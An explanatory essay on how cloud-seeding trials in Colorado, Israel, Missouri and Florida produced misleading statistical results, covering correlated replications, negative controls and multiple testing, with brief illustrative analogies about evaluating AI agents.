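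Other patterns in the data seemed consistent with a seeding effect. On unseeded days, snowfall dropped sharply once the 500-millibar temperature rose above −20°C, while on seeded days snowfall kept increasing. Snowfall also lasted longer on seeded days without becoming heavier, which is roughly what a small, steady supply of silver iodide from the ground might do. Rangno recalls in *Cloud Seeding History* that nobody at the Bureau's planning conferences questioned the Colorado results, because the findings fitted together so well.

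Climax II and Wolf Creek Pass then gave nearly the same results as Climax I. The Academy's panel concluded in a report that at Climax "precipitation can be substantially increased and on a determinate basis". Rapid progress in the field had prompted the report, according to Physics Today's *NAS-NRC defines goals for weather-modification work* (1974).

### How one accident can look like a law

One chance difference in natural snowfall between seeded and unseeded days could have produced all of these patterns. Suppose seeding does nothing, and natural snowfall averages 5 millimetres of water on cold days and 6 on warm ones. By chance, the unseeded warm days average 4 millimetres and the seeded warm days average 8. Seeding then seems to double snowfall on warm days. Unseeded warm days also bring less snow than cold ones, which makes warm clouds seem short of ice. Heavy storms are often long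 ones, so snow probably also lasts longer on the seeded days. All three patterns come from the same few storms, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

A chance result this large is much more likely in one temperature class than in a whole trial. If daily snow at Climax were as variable as Israeli rain, a trial of 200 days without a control variate would have a typical chance error of about 14%. In a class of 40 warm days, the typical error would be about 35%, and one such class in twenty would show a gain of more than 64% even if seeding had no effect. Rangno says the warm-day results did rest on very small samples, and that people generally failed to notice this.

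The result was also harder to doubt because it matched what the experimenters expected from ice nuclei, although a gain on warm days with a small loss on cold days is a common enough pattern in random data. They could not measure cloud tops directly, so they missed a problem that Rangno and Hobbs later showed, which was that the method of assigning temperatures to days favoured widespread storms with tops far above 500 millibars. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so on a day with −18°C at 500 millibars, a cloud reaching 1.5 kilometres higher has a top near −28°C. By the experimenters' own theory, that cloud has plenty of natural ice.

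### Why the second trial agreed

If the first Climax result was due to chance, Climax II should have revealed it, because it used new random assignments and the experimenters already knew which temperature class they expected to benefit. If two independent trials each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that both give one is 1 in 400, so the panel had good reason to be impressed when both succeeded.

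But the two trials were independent only in their random draws. They shared a target, a method of estimating the temperature aloft, temperature classes and analysts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something in that shared procedure always creates an apparent gain, and that each trial otherwise has a 5% chance of a false positive. If seeding does nothing, the first trial succeeds 24% of the time, and after a first success the second succeeds 84% of the time. If seeding works and each trial has 80% power, the second figure is 85%. After a first success, a second would therefore add almost no evidence that seeding works.

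The shared procedure contained mistakes. In *A reevaluation of the climax cloud seeding experiments using NOAA published data* (1987), Rangno and Hobbs compared the experimenters' precipitation figures for a station near the centre of the target with the government's published figures for the same station, and some differed significantly. Rangno later wrote that the errors mainly favoured seeded days in the warm class, and that once he and Hobbs corrected them, Climax II showed neither a seeding effect nor a chance advantage for the seeded days.

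A few recording errors can make seeding appear to increase precipitation. For example, 20 seeded warm days might have a total of 100 millimetres of precipitation, and 20 unseeded warm days the same total. If someone enters one 20-millimetre snowfall from an unseeded day under a seeded day, the totals become 120 and 80 millimetres, and seeding appears to add 50%.

Rangno says the experimenters sincerely believed in the effect, and he doesn't accuse them of fraud, but he points to the pressure they were under. In June 1968, while Climax II and Wolf Creek Pass were still running, the Bureau gave Colorado State and its consultants $468,000 to design the pilot project. The same researchers were planning a large trial on the assumption that their two unfinished experiments would succeed.

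### Six winters at Wolf Creek Pass

The Wolf Creek Pass experiment was a better check than Climax II in one respect, because it took place on a different mountain range. But it was a much smaller trial than it looked. The researchers randomized whole winters, seeding three and leaving three unseeded, so they had only six experimental units.

There are only 20 ways to choose three winters from six. If the three seeded winters were the three snowiest, a randomization test would give a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible value. At a conference in Banff in 1979, Rangno showed that the draw had favoured the seeded winters.

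The pilot project went to the San Juan Mountains because of the apparent success at Wolf Creek Pass. Warm storms brought more snow to the San Juans than to Climax.

### The pilot project

The Colorado River Basin Pilot Project was meant to settle the matter before the Bureau paid for seeding across the West. Its target area covered more than 1,200 square miles (about 3,100 square kilometres). Researchers received a separate million-dollar grant to study how the additional snow would affect plants and animals.

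After five winters, the randomised comparison didn't show the expected increase in snowfall. The project's defenders plausibly blamed the forecasts. Staff had to predict cloud conditions 24 hours ahead, which forecasters of the time could not do reliably, so they seeded many unsuitable clouds. When the project's evaluators divided the days into shorter blocks after the fact, they found signs of a benefit under the cloud conditions that the Climax theory favoured. Some meteorologists took this as confirmation of Climax.

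Paul Mielke, the statistician for the Climax trials, called the short-period results very encouraging in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* (1979). But he noted that a proper repeat of Climax would have used 24-hour units and the same 500-millibar temperature classes, so the six-hour analysis was not a proper repeat. He also doubted that crews could seed only the favourable hours without silver iodide drifting into the unfavourable ones, and wanted someone to repeat the pilot project's own results.

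Aircraft measurements undermined the theory more than the snow gauge results did. Late in the project, crews from the universities of Washington and Wyoming found far more ice crystals in clouds with warm tops than the Climax researchers had reported in 1968. Rangno concludes that these clouds were largely unsuitable for seeding because they already had the ice that seeding was supposed to add. An unlucky draw of storms can't explain this evidence, because it didn't depend on random selection.

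### What the experimenters conceded

The Colorado State meteorologists who ran the Climax experiments found one of the most serious problems themselves while planning a study of whether seeding affects distant areas. They compared seeded and unseeded Climax days at every hourly weather station in the state. Mielke reported that on warm days the gains at Climax were part of a regionwide pattern. Natural storms had been heavier on the seeded days, and he wrote that at least part of the reported increase was a statistical error.

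The regional maps are more persuasive than most criticism of a finished trial because the Colorado State meteorologists weren't looking for a flaw and had good reason not to want to find one. A critic who checks enough weather variables will eventually find one that differs between the groups, even in a properly randomised experiment.

Correcting for the weather was difficult. Few control stations were as high as the Climax gauges, and silver iodide might have reached some of the stations that were. The researchers also tried sorting days into more detailed weather classes, but each class contained so few days that the researchers had to combine Climax I with Climax II. The combined data could no longer show whether the second trial confirmed the first.

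In 1981 Mielke and colleagues published a revised analysis with better controls and still defended an increase on warm days. The experimenters had reported the largest effect in southwest winds. Rangno and Hobbs calculated where those winds would have carried the smoke from the ground burners, and found that it was unlikely to have affected precipitation at Climax. The effect was therefore largest when the treatment probably didn't reach its target, which is a strong sign that something else caused it. Rangno and Hobbs also found that the experimenters had randomised incorrectly, which distorted the picture of natural weather on unseeded days.

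Mielke argued in 1995 that the analysis had been too coarse. He endorsed Grant's idea of dividing each 24-hour unit into eight three-hour periods, because the weather changes less in three hours. This could match snowfall to cloud conditions more closely. The number of experimental units would stay the same, since all eight periods would share one random assignment.

### How far to trust Rangno's version

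Rangno was the only meteorologist and forecaster who worked on the pilot project for all five seasons. In November 1975, he announced in the *Durango Herald* that he would reanalyse all the Colorado State experiments, and he spent much of the next 25 years reanalysing seeding trials. His account is well informed, but he took part in the dispute and believes he won it.

Most of this account agrees with the journals. Mielke's comment confirms that the seeded days were a lucky draw, and Rauber and colleagues judge the results of all three Colorado State and Bureau projects, at Climax, Wolf Creek Pass and the San Juans, to be unreliable. They blame 24-hour units that were too long, the mistaken use of 500-millibar temperatures as cloud-top temperatures, and errors in handling data.

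Rangno makes two claims that go further than the published record. He says that the experimenters verbally retracted both Climax results at Banff, and that by the end of that evening none of the successes behind the pilot project still stood. In print, Mielke conceded only part of the increase, and the team was defending the rest two years later. Rangno also says that no effect remained in Climax II after the corrections. The National Academies' *Glaciogenic and Hygroscopic Seeding*, an appendix to their 2003 report, interprets his and Hobbs's reanalyses as leaving a possible increase of about 10%, which it calls a significant amount.

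An increase that small would still provide a valuable amount of water, but the evidence for it is weak. Detecting it would probably have taken hundreds of experimental units even with forecasts as good as Israel 4's, and Climax had no comparable forecasts. Any average over both trials also includes the first half of Climax I, before the experimenters chose their control stations, and Rangno and Hobbs found no effect in that trial after that point. Seeding may have added a little snow at Climax, but we can't determine from these trials whether it did.

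### Counting confirmations

By 1970 supporters could point to three successful trials. How much three results are worth depends on how closely their errors are related. If *k* equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With three trials and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 trials. Adding more trials of the same kind could never raise it above 2.

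Nobody can calculate ρ for the Colorado trials, but we can ask which mistakes a repeat would have caught. Repeating the experiment at Climax with new random assignments could show that the first result was due to chance, but not that the method of estimating cloud-top temperature was bad. Moving to Wolf Creek Pass could show that the result depended on something peculiar to the Climax site. Neither would reveal that an analyst habitually assigned storms to the wrong days, an error that an outsider eventually found using the published weather records.

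A company testing an AI agent can make the same mistake by running its trial twice. Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 billing questions to a customer service agent and 1,000 to its human staff, then counts how many customers come back with the same problem. In each group, 200 do. All the staff's customers return by chat, but 60 of the agent's customers give up on chat and call instead. If the company counts only chats, it will see 200 returns for the staff and 140 for the agent, so the agent will appear to have 30% fewer.

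If the same team repeats the test with 100,000 customers, it will probably find 30% again, with a much narrower confidence interval. Repeating the test rules out luck, which is especially useful if the improvement in the first trial appeared only among billing questions. But it can't reveal the missing phone calls, so someone outside the team needs to recount the returns from the company's original phone and chat records.

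That recount should come before a larger trial because it is inexpensive and its result is easy to interpret. The Bureau ran the larger trial first. Its pilot project tried to repeat Climax II in a new mountain range, with new instruments and a new way of choosing days, so when it failed, supporters could blame the forecasts or the unsuitable clouds rather than doubt the original claim. Rangno and Hobbs published their comparison with the government's precipitation records 17 years after Climax II ended and 12 years after the pilot project ended.

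## Why was the Israeli evidence accepted and later doubted?

By the early 1980s, doubts about the Colorado trials had left two Israeli trials as the best evidence that cloud seeding works. The 1981 newspaper article *Scientists ask, does rainmaking work?* described the Israeli experiment as the only one that "everybody agrees was impeccably run". A 1982 article in *Science*, which Levin and colleagues cite, was titled "Cloud seeding: one success in 35 years".

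Benjamini and colleagues summarise both trials. Israel 1 ran from February 1961 to April 1967 and covered 364 days. Each day a random draw decided whether crews seeded northern or central Israel, with a buffer zone between the two. Combining both areas, the experimenters estimated that seeding had increased rain by 15% (p = 0.009). Israel 2 covered 388 days from 1969 to 1975. Crews moved the northern seeding line inland to reach the basin that feeds Lake Kinneret, and the experimenters reported a 13% increase in the north (p = 0.028).

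If seeding did nothing and the two tests were independent, results this strong would occur together about one time in 4,000. Crews began seeding the north routinely in November 1975, six years before the final analysis of Israel 2 appeared, and continued until 2013. In the south, researchers ran a third randomised trial, Israel 3, from 1975 to 1995 and found no gain.

### A cloud theory that matched the rainfall

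In 1981, A. Gagin of the Hebrew University gave a physical explanation for the rainfall figures in the Weather Modification Association's *Journal of Weather Modification*. Air that reaches Israel from Europe and Asia carries many fine particles, so clouds there should contain many small droplets. Gagin found almost no droplets larger than 20 micrometres. Droplets that small rarely collide and merge, so rain has to start with ice crystals. Clouds with relatively warm tops had few crystals, so silver iodide could help, while clouds with very cold tops already had enough.

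The theory implied that seeding would work best at intermediate cloud-top temperatures, and the data fit this pattern. Seeding appeared to increase rainfall by 46% on days when the most common cloud-top temperature was between −15 and −21°C. The effect was not significant on days when cloud tops were mostly warmer than −10°C, and there was no effect on days when they were mostly colder than −21°C.

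The location of the rainfall gains was also consistent with an effect of seeding. In Israel 1 the largest gains, about 22%, were 35 to 50 kilometres downwind of the seeding line, which Gagin attributed to the way silver iodide spreads after its release. When crews moved the northern line east for Israel 2, the largest gains were again at about that distance.

People had good reason to find this persuasive, because an effect that appears at the expected temperatures and moves when the aircraft move is harder to dismiss than a single average. But the temperature result came from dividing the trials' days into groups, as at Climax, and it was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 243% for the 46% gain.

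### The southern half of Israel 2

Israel 2 was a crossover trial, like Israel 1. Whenever the draw left the north unseeded, crews seeded a southern target that included central Israel. The published analyses covered only the north until Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990) examined both targets in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*. They found an equally strong apparent loss in the south alongside the gain in the north.

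Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011), in *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati*, put the southern double ratio at 0.85. A crossover analysis would combine this with the northern ratio of 1.13 to give √(1.13 × 0.85) = 0.98, or no gain.

Chance in how days are assigned can produce both results. Suppose seeding does nothing, but natural rain across the country is 15% heavier on the days when the north is seeded than on the days when the south is. Seeding will appear to increase rain by 15% in the north and to reduce it by 13% in the south, where the wetter days are the unseeded ones. Gabriel and Rosenfeld could not tell whether this had happened, whether seeding really had opposite effects in the two areas, or whether only the southern loss was due to chance.

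Israel 3 found no effect in the south in either direction, which makes a real loss there less likely. Whatever the explanation, Israel 2 no longer confirmed Israel 1. Both sides in the later dispute agreed that Israel 2 was meant as a confirmatory crossover trial. The one-in-4,000 figure depends on using only the area where seeding looked successful instead of the comparison of both areas.

### Rain where nobody was seeding

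Rangno and Hobbs (1995), in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments*, looked at rainfall outside the targets. On days when the north was assigned for seeding in Israel 2, rain was heavier across most of Israel and in Lebanon and Jordan. In Israel 1, they found apparent effects in the buffer zone, in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan, and on the Israeli coast only a few kilometres downwind of the aircraft, where silver iodide would have had little time to act.

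This is a negative-control test, in which researchers apply the same analysis to a place, period or outcome that the intervention could not have affected. If they find an "effect" there, something else caused it and may also have caused the apparent effect in the target. A negative control checks whether the finished calculation gives zero where the true effect is zero, whereas a control variate is part of the calculation itself.

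Rain at the coastal stations used as Israel 2's control variate differed much less between the two groups of days than rain almost everywhere around them. Dividing the target area's ratio by the unusually low ratio at these stations made the estimated gain from seeding larger. The experimenters had selected the stations after the trial began, and Rangno and Hobbs found that almost no other stations gave a significant gain in the north.

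The p-value allows for lucky draws, but only on average over all possible draws. The National Academies note that the likelihood of a false gain in the Israeli data turned out to equal the significance level, but that likelihood is the same kind of average. The negative controls show what kind of draw this one was. Suppose seeding does nothing, and 28 of every 1,000 draws would give a gain as large as Israel 2's. Suppose also that in 100 of the 1,000 draws the seeded days bring heavier rain across the whole region, and that 25 of the 28 false gains come from those 100. Once we know the real draw was one of the 100, the chance of a false gain rises from 2.8% to 25%.

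Extra rain outside the target could also mean that seeding reached farther than planned. In 1973 Brier and two of the Climax researchers, Grant and Mielke, found even more significant increases east of the Jordan River than in Israel 1's central target, and discussed them as "extended area effects" of seeding. But silver iodide disperses as it drifts, so its effect should normally weaken with distance. A stronger effect farther away is easier to explain by the weather. Gauges upwind of the aircraft would be the best test, but the area upwind of Israel is mostly sea.

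### Storms that carried rain inland

Levin and colleagues found that the deep lows that carry rain inland were more common on Israel 2's seeded days. These lows brought half of all the rain on seeded days, compared with 37% on the other days, and probably favoured the north. They may also explain Gagin's map, because on days with such lows, gauges far from the coast would show the largest gains even without silver iodide.

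Levin and colleagues used central Israel as a negative control. The table shows average rain on the days assigned to the north divided by average rain on the trial's other days.

| | Coast | Inland | Double ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Israel | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| Central Israel | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.15 |

If central Israel shows how much rain the storms would have brought to the north without seeding, then seeding multiplied the north's rainfall by 1.13/1.15, a loss of about 2%.

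Central Israel is not a clean negative control, however, because crews seeded it on the days when they left the north unseeded. The 1.15 is therefore largely the inverse of the ratio that showed a loss in the south (1/1.15 is 0.87). If seeding really reduced inland rain in the centre, it could produce this ratio even if the storms were alike on both kinds of day. Nobody seeded Lebanon on either kind of day, but the usual west-south-westerly wind could have carried silver iodide from northern Israel into part of it. Seeding could explain both results only if it reduced rain in central Israel and increased it in Lebanon, whereas a run of naturally wetter storms on the days when crews seeded the north explains both.

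The comparison is also imprecise. The p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 6% for the northern double ratio. If the central ratio is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the estimated loss of 2% has a standard error of about 9%, so a true gain of 10% would still be possible.

Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati defended the trials in *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*, citing a 1992 analysis in which the difference in storms explained less than half of the northern effect. By the figures in Levin and colleagues' reply, that leaves about 8 of the 13 percentage points for seeding. Levin and colleagues answered that the same reasoning should apply to the 15% loss in the south. Storms would then account for about 6 points of the loss and seeding for 9, which would mean that seeding reduced the rain, contrary to the result of Israel 3.

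They also reported that 20 weather variables explained only about 43% of the variation in how rain divides between the coast and the hills, so nobody can separate a 5% storm effect from an 8% seeding effect. That objection is fair, but it also means nobody can show that storms explain the whole 13%. The best remaining test would be to fit a model to storms from the 1950s, before the trials, and use it to predict the ratio of hill to coastal rain on each day of Israel 2. Averaging over almost 400 days would remove much of the noise, though probably not enough to detect an effect of a few per cent.

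The defenders had a better argument about Israel 1. In a crossover trial, storms that bring heavy rain to both areas on the same days largely cancel out, so the kind of imbalance found in Israel 2 can't explain the 15% rainfall increase reported for Israel 1. But a crossover doesn't help if the centre happens to get its heaviest storms on its own seeded days. According to the reply, most of Israel 1's significant results came from the centre, where seeded days were much rainier.

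The original daily data would help settle this, but they appear to be lost. When reviewers for Israel's water authorities asked for them in the 2000s, the people responsible said the data were on computer tapes that would be difficult, if not impossible, to recover.

### Clouds that already had ice

Rangno and Hobbs also disputed Gagin's account of the clouds. They concluded that Israeli clouds contain large droplets and considerable natural ice at fairly high temperatures, which would leave little for silver iodide to add. In a 1996 study, Levin and two co-authors reported that clouds at temperatures as high as −10°C often held more than 100 ice crystals per litre, over ten times as many as Gagin had found.

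Aircraft measurements can settle this kind of question, and the defenders largely accepted the results. Rosenfeld and Freud (2011), in *Microstructure of convective and orographic clouds*, reported that sea spray puts large drops into clouds arriving from the Mediterranean. These clouds rain quickly and are unlikely to respond to seeding. Rosenfeld and Freud proposed that seeding had mainly increased rain from clouds that form over the Galilee hills and the Golan Heights, which take in less spray and contain plenty of supercooled water. *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment* (2015) presents similar evidence and acknowledges that a lack of physical evidence had reduced confidence in the statistical results.

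The new theory may be right, but it can't support the old results as Gagin's theory once seemed to. Its supporters developed it after the trials were over, so testing it required a new trial. It also fits poorly with Israel 2's largest apparent gain, about 26%, which was in the Hula Valley. Levin and colleagues point out that the air there is not rising over hills.

### Dust in the south

Rosenfeld and Farbstein argued in 1992 that desert dust made the south different. If dust already seeds the southern clouds naturally, silver iodide would add nothing, and the failure of Israel 3 would be weak evidence about the north. However, natural seeding explains the absence of a gain better than it explains a 15% loss. The dust explanation also makes Israel 1 harder to defend, because that trial's strongest results came from the centre, where dust was also supposed to make seeding ineffective.

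Researchers could test the dust theory by measuring dust before randomly choosing whether to seed. They would predict that seeding increases rainfall on dust-free days but not on dusty ones. The test needs new days because anyone sorting the old ones already knows which pattern would support the original result.

### Did pollution hide a gain in the north?

Once seeding in the north became routine, researchers no longer had a randomised comparison. In *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel*, Nirel and Rosenfeld (1995) instead used historical target-control regression and estimated gains of 6 to 11% through 1990. A later analysis found no gain by 2002, and Levin and colleagues calculated a double ratio of 1.00 for 1949 to 2007. Without random assignment, any of these estimates could be biased. In the last, for example, many of the unseeded days came from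 before the programme or had weather that crews considered unsuitable.

Givati and Rosenfeld suggested that seeding still worked but that air pollution had been suppressing rain over the hills. If pollution removed 10% of the hills' rain and seeding added 11% to what was left, the two effects would almost exactly cancel (0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00). A comparison with cleaner years would then show no gain, even though stopping the programme would reduce the hills' rain by about a tenth.

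This defence conflicts with Nirel and Rosenfeld's method, which they justified by arguing that the relationship between target and control rain was stable. If pollution was steadily lowering the hills' share, that relationship was not stable. Their estimate of 6 to 11% would then be too low, which helps the case for seeding, but they would also lose their reason for trusting it.

The two sides disagreed on whether the hills' share of the rain had declined. Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2008) compared rainfall in the mountains with rainfall on the seashore and found no sign that pollution had suppressed it. Givati and Rosenfeld responded in *Comments on "Does air pollution really suppress precipitation in Israel?"* that an objective selection of gauges reproduced their original finding. In their *Reply*, Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2009) observed that the result for central Israel depended on how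 closely the chosen gauges had to correlate with those in the mountains. Agreeing on a list of gauges before calculating anything would settle this part of the dispute.

The timing of the change is some evidence against pollution as the explanation. Levin and colleagues found that the ratio of target to control rain on seeded days fell below its pre-seeding level in the first three years after Israel 2. Pollution that builds up over decades would not cause such a sudden drop, but a drop would follow if the earlier high ratio had been luck. However, one sharp fall is weak evidence because the ratio was always unstable. In the Hula Valley, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 between periods with equal coastal rain.

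### What a new trial could decide

In a new randomised trial, pollution affects seeded and unseeded days alike, so the argument over gauges does not arise. In the example above, such a trial would measure the full 11%. The estimated gain in Israel 4 was only 1.8%, which counts against the pollution defence. If seeding truly added 11%, an estimate that low would still occur about one time in nine, so the result does not rule the defence out. The trial also tested the revised theory about hill clouds, because it took place in the basin where the defenders expected seeding to work best.

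Israel 4 could not show what seeding did between 1961 and 1975, because the seeding had changed since then and the atmosphere may have changed too. Crews in Israel 4 could use a flight path much farther inland, and they also ran 16 ground generators in the target area.

The effect may not have declined at all. The standard error is about 6% for Israel 2's northern estimate and 7% for Israel 4's. With errors that large, two trials of an unchanged effect would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time. The first estimate may have been too high, as statistically significant results from small trials tend to be.

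Israel could have tracked the effect of seeding over time by leaving a random fifth of suitable storms unseeded after 1975. At Israel 4's pace, 38 winters would have provided about 1,100 experimental units. With coastal rain as the control variate, that would have given an 80% chance of detecting a 14% effect, close to the one claimed for Israel 2. Israel would have given up about a fifth of whatever water seeding added.

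### Checking where an AI agent had no influence

Suppose a city lets an AI agent control the traffic lights in its northern districts on randomly chosen days, and injury crashes there are 12% lower on those days. The southern districts use the old timers every day, so they can serve as a negative control. If crashes in the south are 10% lower on the agent's days, those days probably happened to have better weather. Adjusting for this by dividing 0.88 by 0.90 leaves a reduction of about 2%.

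The city should first consider whether the agent could have affected the south. If it moves traffic more smoothly through the north, drivers may switch to northern routes, and crashes in the south may fall because fewer cars are there. Traffic counts would help distinguish this effect from that of good weather.

A negative control must also respond to whatever might be biasing the main result. If that is rain, the city could use injuries from slipping on wet pavements, which rise with rain and are almost unaffected by the timing of traffic lights. Kitchen burns are also unaffected by the agent, but they wouldn't reveal the bias, because they would look the same on both groups of days even if all the agent's days had been sunny. The city should choose its negative controls before it sees the results, because with twenty of them, one would on average differ significantly by chance.

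With software, a developer can create a negative control on purpose. For a few weeks before the trial starts, the assignment system labels each case "agent" or "staff", but staff handle all of them. Online experimenters call this an A/A test. If the cases labelled "agent" have better outcomes, the agent can't be the reason, and the fault may be in the random draw or in how the system records outcomes for each label.

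An A/A test can still miss a problem that appears only when the agent acts, such as customers giving up on its chat and phoning instead. Checking an outcome the agent should not change, such as the number of customers who report a fault for the first time, can reveal some of these problems. If first reports by chat are also 30% lower for customers assigned to the agent, either those customers had fewer faults by chance or the chat records are missing some of their faults.

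## How does analysing one trial in many ways create false effects?

If seeding does nothing, a single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive rises to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. Researchers can reach twenty tests quickly, for example by comparing rainfall and radar echoes, during and after seeding, on five kinds of day. Results from the same storms usually tend to agree, which lowers the chance of getting any false positives, but twenty tests will still produce one on average.

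The statistician William Kruskal found an example in a concert programme. His wife and the two other violists all had surnames beginning with K, and he put the chance of this at about 1 in 8,000. He then noticed that 77 of the 96 singers had surnames beginning with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, about 3.5 standard errors more than expected from the local telephone directory. But he would have been just as struck by matching first names, matching last letters or a run of K, L and M, and with so many possible coincidences he was likely to find one.

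The number of tests in a published paper can be much smaller than the number of analyses the researchers could have chosen. During Israel 1, the statisticians had to decide whether to change the hour at which each rain day began, the boundary of the target, the control variate and the significance test. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses. If researchers make such choices after seeing how they affect the result, the analysis they publish may be the most favourable of the 16, even if they never ran the others.

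Exploratory analysis searches data for patterns, and confirmatory analysis tests one claim, fixed beforehand, on new data. In a confirmatory test, a p-value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce such a result one time in a hundred. The same p-value from a search doesn't mean this, but it is a reason to look for the pattern in other data.

### Less rain on seeded days in Missouri

Roscoe Braham's group at the University of Chicago ran Project Whitetop in Missouri during the summers of 1960 to 1964, aiming to avoid the statistical mistakes of the 1950s. Braham describes the study area as a circle with a radius of 60 miles (97 kilometres), with a radar at its centre and 49 recording rain gauges. The researchers chose 198 suitable days and randomly assigned 102 of them to seeding. On seeded days, three aircraft released silver iodide for six hours along a 30-mile line on the upwind side.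 Each hour, the researchers estimated where the silver iodide had drifted, treated that area as the target and used the rest of the circle as the control.

Relative to the control area, the target had less rain and fewer radar echoes with seeding, though the statistical evidence for less rain was very weak. The researchers then divided the days by the height of the tallest echoes. On days with tops between 20,000 and 40,000 feet (about 6 to 12 kilometres), seeding appeared to increase rain by 68 to 100%. On the 85 days with taller echoes, it appeared to reduce rain sharply. Braham suggested that the large clouds already had enough natural ice and that the silver iodide overseeded them, creating so many crystals that few could grow heavy enough to fall. Aircraft had detected plenty of natural ice in the unseeded clouds, which supports this explanation.

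But the researchers also divided the days by wind speed, wind direction and hours of burner use. With echo height, this makes at least ten groups. Testing each group for rain and for echoes, during and after seeding, would take 40 tests, and two should be significant by chance. Braham acknowledged that they made these divisions after the fact, and said he relied on how the whole pattern fitted the physics.

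Echo height is a risky way to divide the days because seeding may change it. R.D. Elliott, a commercial seeder, pointed out that if seeding made clouds taller, it would move some days into the tall group. Suppose that without seeding, two medium days would bring 2 and 6 millimetres of rain, and two tall days would bring 12 and 20. If seeding makes the clouds tall on the 6-millimetre day without changing the rainfall, the medium average falls from 4 to 2 and the tall average falls from 16 to about 12.7. Seeding then appears to reduce rain in both groups, although the total is the same. This regrouping could explain some of the apparent loss on tall days, but it makes the gain on medium days harder to explain.

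### Rain missing 180 miles away

The control area was also drier on seeded days. Neyman objected to using it as a control because seeding might have affected it too. Braham thought the drier weather across the whole circle was more likely natural variation that the random draw had not balanced.

Neyman and Elizabeth Scott's group at Berkeley looked further out, in six rings reaching 180 miles (290 kilometres) from the centre. Every ring had less rain on seeded days. Dawkins and Scott estimated the loss for the whole region at about 20%, with a p-value of 0.14. If seeding caused it, the region lost about four million acre-feet of water a season, or roughly 5 cubic kilometres. Meteorologists replied that no theory explained effects at such distances, especially to the west, which was normally upwind.

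The Berkeley group then sorted the days by wind and weather type. On days with some easterly wind, which they called E-days, the loss ranged from 43 to 63% across the rings and was significant in all of them. On the other days no ring had a significant change. Braham objected that this was another division made after the fact. Dawkins and Scott denied having searched for the days with the worst losses, and said that all four of their classifications had separated days with large losses from days with little or none. Even so, four classifications with two classes each and six rings allow 48 overlapping comparisons, and a researcher can notice the worst of them without searching for it.

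The Berkeley group's next study weakened the case that seeding had caused the losses. Lovasich, Neyman and colleagues (1971), in *Hypothetical Explanations of the Negative Apparent Effects of Cloud Seeding*, examined the ten hours before seeding was due to start. Some areas far upwind already had much less rain on the E-days that crews later seeded than on the unseeded E-days, and seeding can't have caused that difference because no silver iodide had yet been released. The seeded days were also hotter and less cloudy for several hours beforehand.

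Braham wasn't persuaded, partly because this study also relied on the E-day division. The study compared three measures of rain in eight areas, making 24 overlapping tests, so multiplicity weakens its p-values too. But its conclusion doesn't depend much on those p-values. Those mornings were dry, and dry weather tends to persist into the afternoon whatever the cause, so some of the later shortage of rain would have occurred without seeding.

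Neyman suspected that the crews had not followed the random draw. Field staff held the envelopes, and he thought the pilots had probably heard radio forecasts of approaching storms. He also noted that the researchers had sometimes departed from their rules for choosing days. Braham answered that they always made the draw after every other decision, and that an outside group had processed the gauge readings without knowing which days were seeded. Neyman conceded that a lucky draw would explain the dry mornings without any misconduct. Later in 1979, he omitted Whitetop from his evidence for distant effects of seeding.

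Elliott wrote that Whitetop "broke all records for the number of reanalyses." The reanalyses could not establish whether seeding reduced rain, because they all examined the same 198 days. A new trial could have tested whether seeding reduces rain from tall clouds, but Braham hesitated to urge one because it might reduce rain in a region that needed it.

### Six or seven days in Florida

The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment (FACE) had separate exploratory and confirmatory phases. It tested dynamic seeding, in which silver iodide freezes much of a cloud's supercooled water at once. Freezing releases heat, which should make the cloud grow taller, last longer and produce more rain.

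The first phase ran for five summers between 1970 and 1976, over a target area of 13,000 square kilometres. *Rainfall Results, 1970-1975* (Woodley, Simpson and colleagues, 1977) analysed the first 48 randomised days, at first without dividing them into groups or adjusting for other variables. After one more summer, *NOAA's Florida area cumulus experiment* (Woodley, Simpson and colleagues, 1977) called the results "most encouraging".

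However, Joanne Simpson, one of the experiment's leaders, wrote that six or seven "blockbuster" seeded days were mainly responsible for the difference. An equation based on the weather suggested that those days would have been quite dry without seeding. But the researchers developed the equation by exploring the same trial's data, which makes it weaker evidence than if they had fixed it beforehand. The wettest days may also have ended up in the seeded group by chance. If the trial had included ten very wet days, chance alone would have put at least seven of them in the seeded group 17% of the time.

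The researchers wrote down how they would run and analyse the second phase before it began in 1978. *FACE-2 data reductions and analyses (prior to disclosure of the treatment decisions)* (1981) presents rainfall and weather data for 61 days, which the team processed before learning which days the crews had seeded. The second phase did not confirm the first phase's increase in rain.

This failure is strong evidence against a very large effect, but a moderate one is still possible. Even if Florida's summer rain were as predictable as Israel's winter rain, seeding would have to increase rain by about 38% for a 61-day trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Florida's rain is probably less predictable, so the increase would probably have to be larger.

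*Results of seeding for dynamic effects on rain-cell properties in FACE-2* later used radar data from the second phase to study individual rain cells and reported signs that seeding affected them. This was a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but it used the confirmatory data for exploration, so testing the new claim would require a third trial.

### Four trials with salt

Researchers can also correct for running many tests within a single trial. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% error rate equally among the planned tests, so with five tests, each needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower. If seeding does nothing, the chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, however much the tests overlap.

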